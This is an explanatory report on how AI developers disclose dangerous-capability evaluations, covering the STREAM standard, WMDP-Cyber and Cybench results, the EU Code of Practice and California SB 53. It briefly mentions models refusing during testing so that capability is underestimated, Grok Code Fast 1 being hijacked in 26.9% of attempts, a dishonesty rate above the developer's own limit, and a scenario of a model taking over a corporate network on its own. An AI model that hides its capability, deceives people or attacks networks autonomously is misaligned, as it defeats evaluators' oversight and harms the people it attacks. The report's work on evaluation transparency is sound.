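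Only information in the model report counts, so the developer has to repeat the human scores even if they are in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This saves readers from assembling the evidence from several documents, as they must to compare Grok Code Fast 1 with Grok 4.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. But a clear description would at least let readers see that the test was useless.

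### What the 2025 comparison found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all published before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

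The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. One of the tests for which the Gemini report met 5 was WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which belong to the same benchmark as WMDP-Cyber.

The researchers counted 23 criteria instead of 28 in the overall comparison, apparently because some are alternatives, such as human and automatic grading. If each criterion is scored by the best of the three reports, the companies together met 8 of the 23 fully and another 8 partly. Any single report generally met far fewer, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. But no report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.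 The last two are especially important for a low score, because they help readers judge whether the model could have done better and whether a better score would have changed the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also give an example of how a test's format can hide an improvement from readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

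The study is small, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own standard. They chose companies that were among the most open about such tests, so typical reports were probably worse.

By a rough count, the Grok Code Fast 1 card at least partly meets about 7 of the 19 criteria that would apply to its WMDP-Cyber score. xAI described the threat, the model version, the removal of safeguards and the use of tools, and gave a score, a comparison and a conclusion. It left out the number and format of the questions, the score's uncertainty, an example question, a human baseline and any result that would have changed its conclusion.

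### Adapting STREAM to cyber tests

McCaslin and colleagues thought extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but there does not appear to be a cyber version yet. Many criteria would need no change, including those on the model version, safeguards, uncertainty and conclusions. Others would need more specific wording, and the table includes some suggestions.

| Subject | Written security test | Hands-on task |
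|---|---|---|
| Threat | Share of questions about attack rather than defense | Stage of an attack, and whether anyone defends the target |
| Size | Number of questions and the guessing level | Number of tasks and their difficulty |
| Scoring | Whether refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong | How the software confirms success and rules out shortcuts |
| Elicitation | Web search, other tools and reasoning effort | Attempts per task, tools, agent software and limits on time or text |
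| Human baseline | Scores of security staff and beginners | Time taken by human teams |

The threat is harder to define in cybersecurity than in biology. xAI noted in its model card that few cybersecurity topics are useful only to attackers, so its tests also measure skills that help defenders. A cyber checklist should therefore require developers to explain which attack a test relates to, not just call it "dual-use".

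A model card should also separate claims about knowledge from claims about practical skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats question sets as measures of how broad and deep a model's knowledge is, and recommends hands-on tasks to test whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks.

A developer could state the basic settings of a hands-on test in one sentence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes ran two open models on Cybench and another set of puzzles. For the baseline, they gave each model ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and two tools for running commands and code. They then varied the settings and estimated how much each one affected the success rate. xAI's Cybench results would be easier to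 interpret if the company had stated its settings.

STREAM also applies to one test at a time, so whatever the field, it can't reveal that a company left a test out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting scheme, asks developers about unreported evaluations and about results from versions other than the released model. The first question would cover Amazon's omission of WMDP-Cyber, if Amazon ran that part of the benchmark, and the second would cover xAI's use of a near-release version.

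### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists Amazon as a signatory to the whole code and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. It does not list Meta. Companies that don't sign must show their compliance another way.

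Signatories send a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all relevant test results, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines;
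- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test; and
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited.

These requirements cover most of what the cards in earlier sections lacked. Random samples are particularly useful because a company that chooses its own examples can pick reassuring ones.

Cyberattacks are one of four risks that every signatory to the EU code must assess. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also include a safety margin that allows for testers failing to get the model's best performance. An unexplained statement that a model is below a threshold would not meet these requirements.

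The EU code's examples of test methods include question-and-answer sets, hands-on tasks, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and uplift studies. But companies must choose methods that suit the risk, and must also do more open-ended testing. The code's description of cyber risk includes automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing, which a question set does not test directly, so a WMDP-Cyber score could be only part of the evidence. The code also allows lighter automated tests as regular checks between full assessments, and a question set is better suited to that role.

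The code's minimum standard for elicitation is that testers match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools that users are likely to have. Testers should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering help to fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Amazon had this problem with refusals when it tested Nova Premier, which it released before the code existed.

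The code gives the public limited information. Companies send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial details. The AI Office might therefore know SpaceXAI's thresholds for Grok 4.6 even though the public does not.

Second, if a company can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, it doesn't have to publish even a summary or bring in outside testers. It must justify the comparison to the AI Office. But if the reference model was on the market before the code was published on July 10, 2025, it need not have gone through the full assessment, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risk unacceptable. A chain of comparisons could therefore start from a model that nobody has thoroughly tested.

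### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

These large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. xAI published its December 2025 framework the day before the law took effect. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a model card can satisfy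 this duty. The act does not specify details such as question counts, elicitation or error margins, so a company could probably comply with a short summary without them.

SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks either. The ban exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerely believing a careless claim would not be enough.

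A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty applies only to large developers.

The ban covers few claims based on a security-knowledge score. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the definition also requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight, so a claim that a model would not help a human hacker, the concern in Amazon's threshold, would usually fall outside the ban. The act also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, which probably includes the answers to most WMDP-Cyber questions. Claims about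 automated attacks, such as Meta's scenario of a model taking over a well-protected corporate network by itself, are closer to what the ban covers.

xAI's claim that Grok Code Fast 1 presents a low risk of malicious use and loss of control is broad enough to include catastrophic risk. But xAI made it four months before the law took effect, and the card does not disclose how much computing power the model's training used.

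SpaceXAI's statement that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's thresholds is a more likely candidate for a violation of SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements about a company's framework does not depend on the definition of a cyberattack. The statement may well be true if the company has internal thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches thresholds, but does not clearly require it to publish the numbers.

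The law also penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. This may discourage them from publishing numbers, since they can avoid clear violations by setting vague limits. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized xAI for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate well above the limit the company had set a week earlier. If the law had been in force and had covered the model, that would have been a much clearer case of noncompliance than anything about the model's security knowledge.

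It is unclear whether any authority has acted on a knowledge-score claim under either set of rules. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls began only on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Of the claims by xAI, Amazon and Meta examined earlier, only the one about Grok 4.6 came after that date.

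### Grok Code Fast 1's conclusion, rewritten

The author, not xAI, wrote the following paragraph to suggest how xAI could have stated its conclusion about hacking. A dagger (†) marks each fact or judgment that is not in the Grok Code Fast 1 card.

> Grok Code Fast 1 answered 62.1% of 1,987† WMDP-Cyber questions correctly (±2.1 points†; guessing gives 25%†), which indicates substantial security knowledge†. It solved 9 of 40 Cybench tasks (95% interval: 12% to 38%†). We tested a near-release version with tools, including search, and without safeguards. Grok 4 scored 79%† on WMDP-Cyber and 43%† on Cybench in a partly different set-up†, and unnamed outside testers judged Grok 4 weaker than a professional at complete attacks†. We believe Grok Code Fast 1 adds little to what attackers can do with Grok 4†, but it is easier to hijack (26.9% of attempts succeeded, against 2%† for Grok 4). We did not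 test persuasion, and we report no tests of complete attacks† or of how much the model helps novices†. We would revisit our conclusion if Grok Code Fast 1 beat Grok 4 on hands-on tests or helped novices more†.

The error margin assumes that xAI used all 1,987 questions. In the rewrite, I left out xAI's claim of "low risk" because the scores support only the comparison with Grok 4. I also left out biological weapons and loss of control, which would need their own paragraphs.

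xAI could have supplied most of the marked facts easily. The number of questions and the guessing level follow from published descriptions of the test, and the error margins take a line of arithmetic each. Grok 4's scores and hijacking rate, and the outside testers' verdict, were in xAI's own card from six days earlier. Naming the testers might have required their permission. Only tests of complete attacks and of help to novices would have needed substantial new work.

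The last sentence of the rewrite isn't precise enough, because xAI would also need to decide in advance how large a lead on Cybench would count.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Fuller reporting takes time, and developers often write model cards under pressure to release quickly. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the extra work by asking mainly for information that a careful tester would already have. They provide a three-page template, and when they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They are assessing their own standard, though they adjusted it after feedback from AI companies. The comparison by Reed and colleagues also suggests that most individual items are manageable, since at least one of the three companies had already reported some of the relevant information for 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria. It doesn't show that one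 company could easily report every item.

Better testing costs more than better reporting. A human baseline requires recruiting people, and thorough elicitation takes skilled staff and computing power. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for testing most risks, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every month. A developer without the money or time for such testing can still report, at no extra cost, that it did not do it. Readers will then rightly trust a low score less.

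Another objection is that details about dangerous tests could help attackers. This objection is weak for written security tests, because the number of questions, the score expected from guessing and the state of the safeguards do not help anyone plan an attack, and the WMDP-Cyber questions are already public. The concern is more serious for hands-on tests, where a successful attempt may contain a working exploit, and the prompts and software that produced the best results could help a criminal reproduce them. Elicitation methods may also be valuable to competitors.

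McCaslin and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details from the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms publicly what it saw. SB 53 also allows companies to remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, where they can do so safely, describe what kind of information they removed and why. An independent body's confirmation is useful only if readers know who gave it and what they checked. xAI refers to testers of Grok 4 without naming them or saying what they checked.

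Longer cards might also go unread. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to fit on one or two pages, and a full STREAM account of a dozen tests would take many more. But the people most likely to use the details are specialists, who can explain the results to others, as Reed and colleagues did for three long reports. Most readers need only a short statement of the conclusion and its main weaknesses, about the length of the rewritten paragraph. The details can go in an appendix, where a fixed order would make a developer's omissions easier to find.
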